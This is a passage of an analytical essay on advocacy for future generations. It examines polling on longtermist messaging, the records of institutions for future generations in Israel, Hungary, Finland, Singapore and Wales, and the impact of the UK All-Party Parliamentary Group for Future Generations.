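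The best evidence against Zabel's view is her own observation that, when she wrote the first draft in 2022, she knew relatively few people working full-time on risks from AI or biotechnology who had been drawn in by existential risk alone. One reader, Jelle Donders, added that longtermists will take existential risk seriously for as long as it is a top priority, but people who join to fight one danger may not switch to another when priorities change.

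Some organisations were replacing the language of longtermism with that of catastrophic risk. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023), Barnes noted that Open Philanthropy had renamed its longtermist community team after global catastrophic risks. He mildly opposed the trend, which he thought might bring more money to the causes that both labels cover but hurt longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes.

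MacAskill replied to Alexander that advocates should promote their goals and not just the means they currently favour. For example, people who eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. Campaigners who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s left environmentalists hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy. He feared that campaigning on "existential risk" could go wrong in a similar way. Someone who learns how much AI might benefit people alive today, and who thinks the danger is small, may want companies to build it faster.

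This is a serious problem for the argument from self-interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a very advanced AI now has a 5% chance of killing everyone and otherwise leads to a cure for ageing, and that waiting sixty years would cut the risk to 1%. A fifty-year-old would almost certainly die before the delayed cure arrived, so they have a selfish reason to take the 5% gamble. Later generations would much prefer the delay. Their interests conflict with those of the living even though the danger is imminent, so Founders Pledge's distinction between imminent and distant risks doesn't cover every case.

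MacAskill also worried about futures in which AI kills nobody but makes bad values permanent, which a warning about death would not help prevent. He wanted advocates to try both messages and see how well each caught on.

His reply matters more for some campaigns than for others. A DNA-screening rule protects the living and their descendants in the same way, and legislators can vote for it without agreeing on why. An AI regulator will make decisions for decades, some of them about how long to wait, so it matters a good deal whether the law requires it to consider people who aren't born yet.

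### How people respond to each message

MacAskill warned that it is easy to guess wrong about which messages will work. Three pilot studies published in November 2024 by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, support him. Forecasters on an online prediction market had tried to predict six of the results and got four wrong. The results were less favourable to the word "longtermism".

In one study, about 2,100 US adults rated several ideas. A third of them saw only the names, a third only short descriptions, and a third both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well. In another study, about 1,200 UK adults gave their highest ratings to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction. Longtermism came last by a wide margin. An estimated 70% of people would choose even the next-lowest idea, "effective giving",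 over longtermism.

They also tested whether stark language puts people off. About 1,400 US adults saw either a mild or a more controversial description of each cause. For pandemics, the controversial version mentioned man-made diseases that could destroy humanity, and participants liked that version about as much as the mild one.

These results don't show that people dislike appeals to future generations. Rethink Priorities described longtermism as concern for a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" and didn't mention anybody's children. In earlier tests, which MacAskill cites in his reply to Alexander, one of the three most popular messages was a warning that your children or grandchildren might face a catastrophe, and another was about a good future for "the children of their children". People may well care about their descendants and still dislike longtermism. If so,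 the future-generations movement already has the better vocabulary, though perhaps only for talking about the next two or three generations. Rethink Priorities warns that the pilots could detect only fairly large differences, and that they tested names and descriptions, not arguments.

Arguments can change how people judge extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, which asked whether human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Only 23% of people thought so without prompting. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These are large effects on a moral judgement, but people will more readily agree that extinction is uniquely bad than agree to a tax.

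Many people worry about AI without any mention of future generations. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a September 2026 survey that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 US adults in the same month. Most worried that AI would harm people of its own accord, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and more wanted to slow it down.

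Agreement that AI should be a priority varies more between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of the 1,001 US voters polled agreed, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The question lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and doesn't mention future generations, so the surveys can't show whether mentioning them would have raised or lowered the students' support.

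## What institutions for future generations have achieved

*Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) compares six current or former institutions for future generations in a survey first published in 2018. It judges each one by its effect on government decisions, whether it got people talking about future generations, and how long it lasted.

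The table covers the five national bodies with the most to teach. The sixth, Scotland's Futures Forum, mainly organised events and studies.

| Body | Mandate | Strongest power | Lifespan | Closest it came to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Advise parliament on bills in 12 policy areas | Delaying bills | 2001–2006 | Notes to its founding law mention genetic engineering |
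| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Protect the right to a healthy environment | Calling for a halt to damaging activities, with police support | 2008–2012, much weaker since | Environmental damage |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Study long-term issues and technology for parliament | Formal replies to the government's reports on the future | Since 1993 | Technology and defence preparedness |
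| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Improve strategic thinking across government | None beyond persuasion | Since 2009 | Methods for anticipating unlikely, high-impact events |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Promote sustainable development in public bodies | Reviews whose recommendations bodies must follow or answer | Since 2016 | Food security, and AI as a threat to jobs |

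### Israel and Hungary

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up its commission in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been the legal adviser to one of its committees. The commission could initiate bills as well as comment on them, according to the World Future Council (2016).

Jones and colleagues say the Knesset commission also had an effective veto over laws that harmed future generations. In practice this was a power to delay bills. *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), published by FDSD, a British charity that works on democracy and sustainable development, explains that the commission could examine any bill that might harm future people and had a right to enough time to do so. A minister who needs a law passed before a session ends has a strong reason to make concessions to anyone who can delay it.

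The commission had a mandate of only five years. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, nobody appointed a successor, apparently to save money. But members of the Knesset also complained that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. The two explanations are hard to separate, since legislators who resent a body are unlikely to make much effort to fund it.

Hungary's ombudsman, who took office in 2008, had a narrower remit but could act directly against businesses and public authorities. The ombudsman had to be an environmental lawyer, and investigated citizens' complaints that their constitutional right to a healthy environment was being violated. The office took on more than 200 substantive cases a year and succeeded in many of them. It could call for an end to an activity that damaged the environment, and the police could enforce this.

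After the Fidesz party came to power, it drafted a new constitution that merged Hungary's four specialised commissioners into a single office. The work on future generations continued there with far less power and money, although John and MacAskill describe the change as a closure.

Jones and colleagues think it likely that the ombudsman's interventions against private and government interests created political pressure to weaken the office. This is plausible, but the merger also affected commissioners whose work had nothing to do with future generations, so Fidesz may simply have wanted fewer independent watchdogs. The ombudsman's initial support from all political sides and from campaign groups did not protect the office.

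### Finland and Singapore

Finland's Committee for the Future has survived for more than thirty years with almost no formal power. Its 17 members are all serving members of parliament and represent the parties in proportion to their seats. Once each parliamentary term, the government reports on Finland's long-term future, and the committee writes parliament's reply. The committee also studies the effects of new technology and can otherwise choose its own subjects. It can't block a law or take up a citizen's complaint.

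Jones and colleagues nevertheless believe the committee has had substantial influence, because it can put subjects on parliament's agenda and the government has tended to accept its replies. That acceptance is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a committee that includes the governing parties may mostly recommend things the government finds acceptable. The committee's membership probably also helps, because a backbencher who has spent four years hearing about demographic change can raise it later as a minister.

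Other parliaments have copied the idea. Finland hosted the first world summit of such committees in 2022, with 26 countries, and by 2025 more than 70 parliaments were taking part. These figures come from *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), a discussion paper by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. The paper argues for a Welsh version, so its account of Finland is naturally favourable.

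Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is a think tank inside the Prime Minister's Office. Its staff teach civil servants to plan with several scenarios, allow for their own biases, and notice "weak signals", early signs of a change that could become important. By the time of the survey, they had worked on automation and jobs, renewable energy, and national identity.

The centre can't make a ministry do anything, and the government could close it at any time. The government has had little reason to do so, because the head of the civil service has praised the centre's work and Singapore's planners have used scenarios since the 1980s. The same party has governed since independence, so ministers can expect to be in power when a long-term policy produces results. A government that expects to lose the next election might treat such a centre differently.

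### Whether powerful bodies provoke their own removal

Jones and colleagues conclude from these cases that politicians tend to reject an institution for future generations if it gets too much power too early. They recommend that Britain start with a body that only monitors, researches and advises, but acknowledge that such a body may be too weak to protect anybody.

The conclusion rests mainly on Israel and Hungary, which had the only two bodies with strong powers among the six in the survey. Politicians closed or weakened both. If they had picked two of the six at random, the chance of picking both strong ones would have been 1 in 15, so the pattern is suggestive.

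But advisory bodies get closed too. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission reported on how government departments were doing and often disagreed with official policy, and the government removed it in 2010. Jones and colleagues discuss this case separately. Adding it to the other six makes seven bodies, of which three lost out, and the probability that chance alone would include both of the strong ones rises to 1 in 7. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which also only advised, makes eight bodies and four losses, and the probability is then about 1 in 5. (These figures count Scotland's Futures Forum as a survivor. The Scottish Parliament has dissolved it as a company but is replacing it with a service of its own.)

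Even the first figure overstates the evidence, because Jones and colleagues drew the idea from these same cases. The two strong bodies also differed from the others in ways besides their powers. Israel's had a fixed term, and Hungary's faced a new government that was rewriting the constitution.

Some powerful watchdogs do last. The Welsh Language Commissioner still has the power to set legal standards and check that public bodies meet them. A watchdog's survival may therefore depend partly on whom its powers threaten. The Israeli commission got in the way of the legislators who decided whether it would continue, which is probably the riskiest way for a watchdog to use its power.

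Strong powers probably make an institution more likely to be abolished, but weak institutions can be abolished too. A statute helps a little, because a government must then go to parliament to abolish the body. Control of the budget may matter just as much. Ministers or legislators who don't want the embarrassment of closing an office can cut its funding or leave the top post empty.

### What Wales's commissioner can compel

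Wales has the most ambitious of the surviving arrangements. Under the 2015 Act, 56 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, local councils and health boards, must set "well-being objectives" and take all reasonable steps to meet them. The objectives must contribute to seven national goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a thriving culture and Welsh language. The bodies must also think about the long term, try to prevent problems, involve the people affected, and coordinate their work with one another.

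The commissioner's job is to help public bodies do this and check how well they are doing. The Act obliges public bodies to follow the commissioner's recommendations, but with some large exceptions that Jones and colleagues, like many others, leave out.

Section 22 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires a public body to take "all reasonable steps" to follow a recommendation from the Future Generations Commissioner, unless the body is satisfied that it has a good reason not to or decides to deal with the matter in another way. In either case, it must publish its reasons. The duty applies only to recommendations from a formal review under section 20, not to the commissioner's ordinary advice or five-yearly reports. *The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), the official text of this part of the Act as it stood in April 2024, contains the same exceptions.

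Suppose the commissioner reviewed how health boards prepare for pandemics and recommended that they keep a year's supply of masks. The boards would have to hand over the relevant information, unless another law prevented it, and publish a reply. But a board could decline because the masks cost too much, or decide to improve hospital ventilation instead. The commissioner could publicly criticise the decision but could not overturn it, fine the board or withhold its funding.

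This is close to the design that looked best in the break-even example, a modest body whose advice the government must answer in public. But commissioners have hardly used it. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the Act by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found only two section 20 reviews in ten years. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, carried out both. She told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act, but that reviews are expensive.

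The commissioner's office costs about £1.6 million a year, while the Welsh public sector spends nearly £30 billion. Howe's successor, Derek Walker, can no longer build up reserves to pay for reviews because the accounting rules have changed. The Welsh Government appoints the commissioner and sets the budget, even though it is one of the bodies the commissioner is supposed to hold to account. The Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee wants ministers to consider handing both tasks to the Senedd.

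Witnesses were about evenly divided on stronger enforcement. Critics said the Act lacks effective enforcement powers, and some pointed out that nobody has used it successfully to challenge a public body's decision. Supporters feared that public bodies would stop asking for help from a commissioner who might punish them. Walker's office receives about 800 requests for advice and assistance a year. Two academics warned against giving a commissioner too much power, citing Israel's short-lived commission, which still influences decisions twenty years later.

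As a compromise, the committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. If the commissioner gains this power and the office survives, that will be useful evidence against the supposed trade-off between power and survival.

### The M4 relief road

The best-known decision associated with the Act is the cancellation of a motorway. The Welsh Government had proposed 23 kilometres of new six-lane road south of Newport to relieve congestion on the M4. The route crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. Howe objected that the road was a short-term solution that did not fit the Act. After an inquiry that sat for 83 days, the inspector recommended building it anyway.

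In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the proposed M4 relief road. Sophie Howe, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, praised the government for considering current and future generations (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). Her praise does not establish that the Well-being of Future Generations Act stopped the road.

Drakeford (2019) gives two other reasons in the formal decision, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*. The cabinet had decided it could not afford the project, so there was no point in compulsorily buying land for it. Drakeford adds that he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the harm to the wetland, its wildlife and its historic landscape.

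Drakeford names the Act in a single paragraph near the end, alongside other legal duties, and says there only that refusing the road would not breach it. But he does list the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires it to have, among the many things he considered.

A decision letter like this is written with the courts in mind, so it may leave out political influences. Howe's objections might have made it easier to refuse the road, or persuaded some of Drakeford's colleagues to value the wetland more highly. But the Act clearly did not determine the decision, because it had also been in force while the government promoted the road and defended it at the inquiry. I think the Act was one influence among several, and probably a smaller one than the cost.

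### What the auditors and the Senedd found

Ten years after the Act, Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) examined how public bodies were applying it and found that it was changing conversations, longer-term planning and some day-to-day decisions. For example, the Bannau Brycheiniog national park authority has a 25-year vision as well as a five-year management plan. Most bodies had made their well-being objectives part of their main corporate strategy.

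Other bodies had given the Act little or no explicit thought, and some objectives may not have been acted on. Only two of four new regional committees that councils run jointly published their objectives by the legal deadline, and some people involved seemed unaware that they had duties under the Act. The health system had particularly far to go. Audit Wales concluded that the Act was not producing the intended system-wide change.

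The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee reached much the same conclusion in March 2026. It heard from nearly 350 members of the public. Few knew about the Act, although they liked its aims once somebody explained them. Many felt the Act had made no difference to housing, river pollution or their town centres. Climate Cymru, a campaign group, complained of box-ticking, and the Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which organisations use the language of the Act while carrying on as before.

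The committee also heard a good deal of praise. Wales's infrastructure commission said the Act had helped change the culture of government, with new teams and ways of making decisions. Most witnesses thought the commissioner was good value for money. Many of them work for organisations that the Act covers or that campaigned for it, so some goodwill was likely.

This evidence does not show what would have happened in Wales without the Act. Direct carbon emissions fell by 27% between 2015 and 2021, but they were falling in the rest of Britain too. Several witnesses, including Howe, acknowledged that it is hard to prove the Act caused any particular decision. The Welsh Government has done some preparatory work on an evaluation but had not committed to a full one before the May 2026 election. The committee wants the new government to review the Act quickly and produce draft findings by June 2027.

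Plaid Cymru's leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, became First Minister after that election. In *A Warning from the Future*, Walker (2026) urged the new government to think a hundred years ahead instead of a hundred days. He has also proposed a Committee for the Future on the Finnish model, which would examine bills for their long-term effects and hold inquiries into emerging risks.

### Whether a general mandate leads to work on catastrophic risk

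There is very little sign that any of these bodies has worked on pandemics, nuclear war or advanced AI.

Wales provides the clearest evidence. The *Future Generations Report 2025* organises the work of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales into five missions: carrying out the Act, climate and nature, health and well-being, culture and the Welsh language, and the economy. Neither these missions nor the report's eleven main calls to action mention preparing for a pandemic, nuclear war or the loss of control over AI. The foreword mentions Covid-19, but as one of the outside pressures on public services. The commissioner's older web page about the role mentions AI because it might eliminate jobs.

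The closest thing to catastrophe planning is a call for a national food resilience plan. The plan would aim to give everyone access to affordable, healthy, local food. It might also help if a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war disrupted harvests abroad, depending on whether the planners had considered anything that severe.

Wales has said little about nuclear war, which is understandable because it has no control over defence. It has also said little about pandemics, which is harder to justify because the Welsh Government runs the health service.

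A better explanation is that the commissioner hears mostly from people with other concerns. Before each major report, the Act requires the commissioner to consult public bodies, voluntary organisations, businesses, trade unions and representatives of local residents. These people know a lot about hospital waiting lists, poverty and polluted rivers, but few of them have reason to bring up engineered viruses. Hungary's ombudsman had a similar problem, since citizens complain about a nearby factory rather than a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. The officials are not at fault, because they are doing the job that the law and the public gave them.

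The other bodies came a little closer to addressing catastrophic risk. The notes to Israel's law mentioned possible harm from genetic engineering and other new technology, which Jones and colleagues call the closest reference to existential risk in any of the mandates. They also say that only one of their six bodies explicitly considered catastrophic or existential risks in its work. They presumably mean Israel's, but they describe no inquiry or bill on the subject, and the notes alone don't show that the body worked on it.

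Finland's committee must study new technology, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales says the committee has influenced thinking about conscription and defence preparedness. Singapore's methods suit rare disasters well. But Jones and colleagues describe no project by either body on pandemics, nuclear war or uncontrolled AI. Their account stops in 2018, and at least one of the two bodies has probably looked at pandemics or AI since then.

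The break-even example assumed that a new body had a 0.3 chance of taking up catastrophic risk. If none of the five bodies counts as having done so, that figure looks too high, though it could still be right, since all five would fail to take it up about 17% of the time if the true chance were 0.3. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, giving one success in seven, or about 0.14. With that figure, the indirect route needs 17.5 comparable decisions to match the direct one, instead of 8.3.

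If Israel's commission counts as a success, or if Finland or Singapore has done serious work since 2018, the same rule gives two in seven, or about 0.29, almost exactly the invented figure. Five cases are too few to settle the matter, especially as the bodies differ so much.

Campaigners can make an institution for future generations more likely to work on catastrophic risk by getting the subject into its mandate. Jones and colleagues recommend that any new institution of this kind have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology as well as environmental sustainability. Israel's experience suggests that this duty should be in the law itself, not just in the notes to it, preferably with a reporting requirement and funding for expertise.

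## A British parliamentary group founded with existential-risk researchers

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan's research also led to a new group in the British Parliament whose mission included catastrophic risk from early on. Two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in autumn 2017, according to *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (Hilton, 2021). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk supported them and provided the group's first secretariat.

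An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is a group of MPs and peers who meet to discuss a subject. Parliament recognises such groups but gives them no powers or money, so charities or companies pay for many of the more active ones. A secretariat organises events, finds speakers and helps members who want to campaign. CSER (2017) explained that the founders chose this model because it offered direct access to politicians without making the group part of the government. Martin Rees, a member of the House of Lords and co-founder of the Cambridge centre, became one of the group's first officers.

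Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon took over with about £30,000. Hilton had worked in the civil service and for an effective altruist non-profit, and Baylon in defence, foresight and think tanks. The group's list of parliamentarians grew from 23 in March 2019 to 100 by January 2021. Hilton reviewed the project in December 2025 in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, written under the username weeatquince (2025).

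Attendance is better evidence of a politician's interest than signing up, which commits them to very little. By mid-2021 about 13 parliamentarians came to a typical event, and the staff considered seven MPs highly engaged, according to the *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021). Natasha Brian, who co-wrote the report, had joined the staff in 2020. The group spent £38,000 in the 15 months to May 2020 and £63,500 in the next 13 months. Most of the money came from funds connected with effective altruism and existential risk.

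### The Lords committee and the review of risk assessment

The APPG for Future Generations had its first concrete result in April 2020. Rees and 16 other members called for an inquiry into how Britain prepares for disasters, and the House of Lords agreed to set up a committee on risk assessment and risk planning for one year. It was one of three such committees that year. Unlike the group, the committee could demand evidence from the government, which would have to respond to its recommendations. The group's impact report for that year cited research showing that governments carry out about 40% of what select committees recommend.

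According to the same report, nobody else was calling for a general inquiry into risk management. But the Lords agreed to the inquiry early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and the pandemic was probably a large part of the reason.

Hilton and Baylon also wrote a paper on what Britain's risk managers could learn from Covid-19, with forewords by a Conservative MP and a Labour MP. In November 2020 Cabinet Office staff told them privately that the government would review how it assesses national risks. The government committed to this publicly in March 2021, in its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, and the deputy national security adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing.

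Five years later, Hilton found noticeable improvements in the National Risk Register, the public version of the government's confidential risk assessment. It was more detailed and relied less on "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which describe a bad but plausible version of each event and so can leave out the most extreme ones. It also assessed some risks over five years instead of two. This matters for rare events, since a disaster with a 1% annual chance has about a 2% chance of happening within two years and a 5% chance within five. The group had asked for changes on both points in its paper.

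Other things had hardly changed. The register still left out AI risk and very unlikely disasters such as supervolcanic eruptions. The Cabinet Office had a new head of resilience, but the post had no statutory powers. The government had promised in 2023 to invite outside experts to challenge its assessments, but Hilton saw no evidence that it had. Spending rules still did nothing to encourage investment in long-term resilience.

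The UK government does consider AI elsewhere. In July 2025 it published its first assessment devoted to medium- and long-term risks, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them. Asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). This may be the wrong category, because a loss of control could be as sudden as a cyber attack, and emergency planners use the register for sudden events.

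The next edition appeared in July 2026 with seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process and cyber attacks on water systems, data infrastructure and the police. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* explains that another addition, "digital resilience failure", drew on lessons from the 2024 CrowdStrike computer outage. The government also announced a campaign to help households prepare for emergencies, which Hilton had found missing seven months earlier. It would be hard to trace any of these changes to a paper from 2021.

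### The Scottish commissioner

The group's other claimed success was in Scotland. Its staff helped Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP and one of the group's vice-chairs, draft a resolution calling for a law on the well-being of current and future generations. The SNP conference passed it in November 2020, and the party's manifesto for the 2021 election promised a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill. The SNP won, and Patrick Harvie, a Green minister in the new government, became responsible for appointing a Future Generations Commissioner.

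Nobody was appointed. The Scottish Government consulted on a bill in December 2023 but decided to reform its existing list of national goals instead. Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own bill in March 2025. It would have required public bodies to consider well-being and sustainable development, and created a commissioner with powers to investigate those bodies.

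By the time a committee examined the bill, the Scottish Parliament had resolved, in September 2025, not to create any more "advocacy-type" commissioners, after a review found that politicians sometimes saw them as a quick win. The Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025) identifies eight existing bodies whose work might overlap with the new commissioner's. One of them, the children's commissioner, opposed creating the new office, which would have cost between £0.7 million and £1.7 million a year to run.

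The committee supported the bill's aims, but a majority recommended that it go no further. Members noted the Welsh auditors' finding that the Welsh Act was not driving system-wide change, so the Act's mixed record became part of the case against the bill.

On 22 January 2026 the bill fell by 91 votes to 25, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026). The SNP voted against it, and Boyack complained that the party had promised this bill in its manifesto (Pickering, in *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill*). The government said it didn't oppose legislation in principle but wanted to finish reforming the national goals first.

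The committee had suggested that the next Parliament might give one of its committees an explicit remit for future generations. SPICe Spotlight's *Scottish Parliament Committees* (2026) lists the 16 committees that the new Parliament set up in June, and none of the remits it describes mentions future generations. Also in June, Carnegie UK (2026) asked party leaders to create a Committee for the Future, so supporters of the failed bill are still trying.

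The bill might have done little about catastrophic risk even if it had passed. Boyack's main example of a long-term problem was climate change, and the commissioner's job would have been to promote sustainable development. Brian and Hilton had wanted "future generations" in the bill's title, and thought the phrase was left out largely because other campaigners preferred the language of sustainable development. This is a small example of the dilution that existential-risk advocates fear from a broad coalition.

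### How Hilton scored the results

Hilton scores each policy change in three ways. *Impact* is low, medium or high, depending on how far the change advances the organisation's long-term goals. *Attribution* is the organisation's share of the outside work behind the change, so the shares of everyone involved add up to 100%. *Counterfactual impact* is the probability that the change would not have happened without the organisation.

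Attribution and counterfactual impact can differ a lot. Suppose ten organisations do equal work on a law, and it would have failed if any one of them had not taken part. Each then has an attribution of 10% and a counterfactual impact of 100%.

| Result and year of scoring | Impact | Attribution | Counterfactual impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of risk assessment, 2021 | High | 85% | 67% |
| Review of risk assessment and Lords committee, 2025 | Medium | 50% | 67% |
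| Scottish commissioner plan, 2021 | Medium | 95% | 95% |
| Scottish commissioner plan, 2025 | Low | 45% | 95% |

Hilton cut the attribution for Scotland because other organisations had kept up the pressure on the government since 2021. But others were also campaigning before 2021. In October 2020, a month before the SNP conference, Scotland's International Development Alliance, a network of more than 200 organisations, asked every party for a "Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill" with an independent commissioner (*Scotland for a Fairer World*, 2020). The manifesto used the Alliance's title for the bill, not the one in Whitford's resolution.

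The Alliance also claims credit. Its page *Wellbeing & sustainable development* says that it and other organisations secured the government's commitment in May 2021, and does not mention the parliamentary group. The resolution may still have mattered, because it came from inside the winning party and because the Alliance's version put less emphasis on representing future people. But a counterfactual impact of 95% means there was only a 5% chance that the SNP would have made the promise anyway, which is very hard to believe when a large network was asking for almost the same thing.

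Brian and Hilton were more careful about the review of risk assessment. Before writing the paper, they would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at less than 10%. They raised it to 33% afterwards because the ease of their success suggested that officials might already have been planning one. The same reasoning applies to Scotland, where a resolution passed by a large majority and was in the manifesto within months, but they didn't use it there.

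Hilton, who ran the group, wrote the first scores with a colleague in a report meant partly for funders, then revised them alone. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, which recommends the group to donors, lists the same achievements but does not score them independently. Hilton deserves credit for publishing lower scores, which few organisations do. An outsider would probably have talked to the Alliance and lowered the remaining 95% as well.

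The revisions also raise the group's estimated cost per policy change. Brian and Hilton estimated that it won one major policy change for every £35,000 it spent, and it had spent £101,500 by June 2021. If Scotland is not counted, and the committee and the review count as one change with a 67% counterfactual impact, the cost is about £150,000 per change. This is still a small sum for a lasting improvement in how a large country assesses its risks, though it excludes the higher salaries that Hilton and Baylon gave up.

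### Specific requests, changing staff and useful allies

Hilton thinks that work on particular risks could have done more good than trying to improve government in general. The group's use of time gives some support to this view. Its staff spent a quarter of their time between 2019 and 2021 supporting Lord Bird's bill for a UK-wide version of the Welsh Act. In one week in January 2021, 66 MPs met the campaign's youth ambassadors, but by October Brian and Hilton recommended less focus on the bill in its current form. The risk-management paper took only an eighth of the staff's time in the year to June 2021 and led to their best-supported result.

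Risk assessment, though, addresses catastrophic risk more directly than a commissioner does, and less directly than a rule for DNA suppliers. None of the group's claimed results focused on just one hazard, so its record can't show that a single-hazard campaign would have gone better. The record also contains some good evidence for an alliance. The request for a Lords committee was about catastrophic risk, and the members who backed it had joined a group for future generations.

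The group's agenda depended heavily on who worked there. Hilton failed to raise enough money to expand it and went down to one day a week in early 2021. After Brian resigned in March 2022, Baylon gradually took over, and the group turned to defence, scenario planning and Ukraine. It published scenarios for what Ukraine might look like in 2040 and helped establish a foresight group in the Ukrainian parliament that was still active in 2025.

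This work may well have been valuable, but Hilton suspects that for a while it did not closely match the interests of the effective altruist donors funding it, and regrets not warning them more clearly. The donors may have had too little influence over their partner's agenda, although the usual worry about such alliances is that rich donors will take it over.

In early 2024 Baylon, the group's only employee, had to stop work because of a family emergency, and there was no steady funding to hire a replacement. The group lost its registration in March and did not hold events again until November 2025. Employing one person keeps costs low but leaves a group at risk of closing if that person is absent. The group has also never published its inquiry into long-term policymaking, which began in 2019 and took evidence from former heads of the civil service and a Nobel laureate in economics. Baylon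 plans to update the draft.

Other organisations followed up the group's work when its staff no longer did. Hilton had expected the results to fade, since someone has to make sure a government keeps its promises. The Alliance, Carnegie UK and Oxfam Scotland kept campaigning, unsuccessfully, for the Scottish bill. There was more progress on risk assessment, where Hilton credits the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with helping to get the government to adopt recommendations.

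The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, pressed the government more directly on resilience to extreme risks, while the parliamentary group brought politicians together around a broad concern for the future and looked for openings. Much of the think tank's campaigning drew on *Future Proof*, a June 2021 report with specific proposals on those risks. But Hilton co-wrote that report, and the group held an online launch event for it. Giving the group exactly half the credit is partly arbitrary because the two organisations were using many of the same ideas.

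## Why institutions still being formed may be easier to shape

The parliamentary group won its inquiry into disaster planning in April 2020, when a pandemic had just begun and the House of Lords was choosing subjects for new committees. A small organisation could make a strategy of such timing by looking for institutions whose mandate, powers, budget and staff are not yet settled.

When a government is drafting a law to create a biosafety agency, a campaigner who wants the agency to plan for engineered pandemics could ask for one extra clause. Ten years later, the same campaigner would have to persuade the agency's managers to drop other work, ministers to find the money, and perhaps parliament to amend the law.

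The argument for acting early needs four things to be true:

1. Few people yet have a stake in keeping the institution as it is.
2. The people drafting its rules want help from outside.
3. The choices they make early on persist.
4. Some of those choices affect catastrophic risk.

### Path dependence, critical junctures and windows

Path dependence means that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so a design persists after the reasons for it have gone. The Simon Institute has argued that UN reforms would create path dependence. Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) illustrates the idea with an urn holding one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The mix of colours eventually settles, but nobody can predict whether it will be 90%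 red or 10%. Early draws affect the result far more than late ones.

Suppose a campaigner who prefers red can add one extra red ball. Adding it before the first draw raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%. Adding it once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour raises that share only to about 50.5%. Acting early therefore helps much more, but it still leaves a 25% chance that black ends up in the majority.

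Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to path dependence. Once a law exists, people acquire skills and build organisations that depend on it, which makes it harder to replace. Those who gain power under the rules can use it to rewrite them in their own favour. Public bodies rarely have rivals that could draw people away if they are badly run, as may happen to a firm, and it is hard to tell which part of a political system caused a bad result. Designers also deliberately make rules hard to change because they expect their opponents to win power one day. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Pierson quotes, observed that they often create "structures that even they cannot control".

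Political scientists call the moments when such paths begin critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define one as a fairly short period in which the usual economic, cultural and organisational constraints on politics loosen. Powerful people then have more options than usual, and their decisions have larger consequences. A small organisation benefits only if one of these people listens to it. Capoccia and Kelemen also criticise scholars for paying much more attention to the stable periods than to the junctures that precede them, so there is limited evidence about who gets their way during a juncture.

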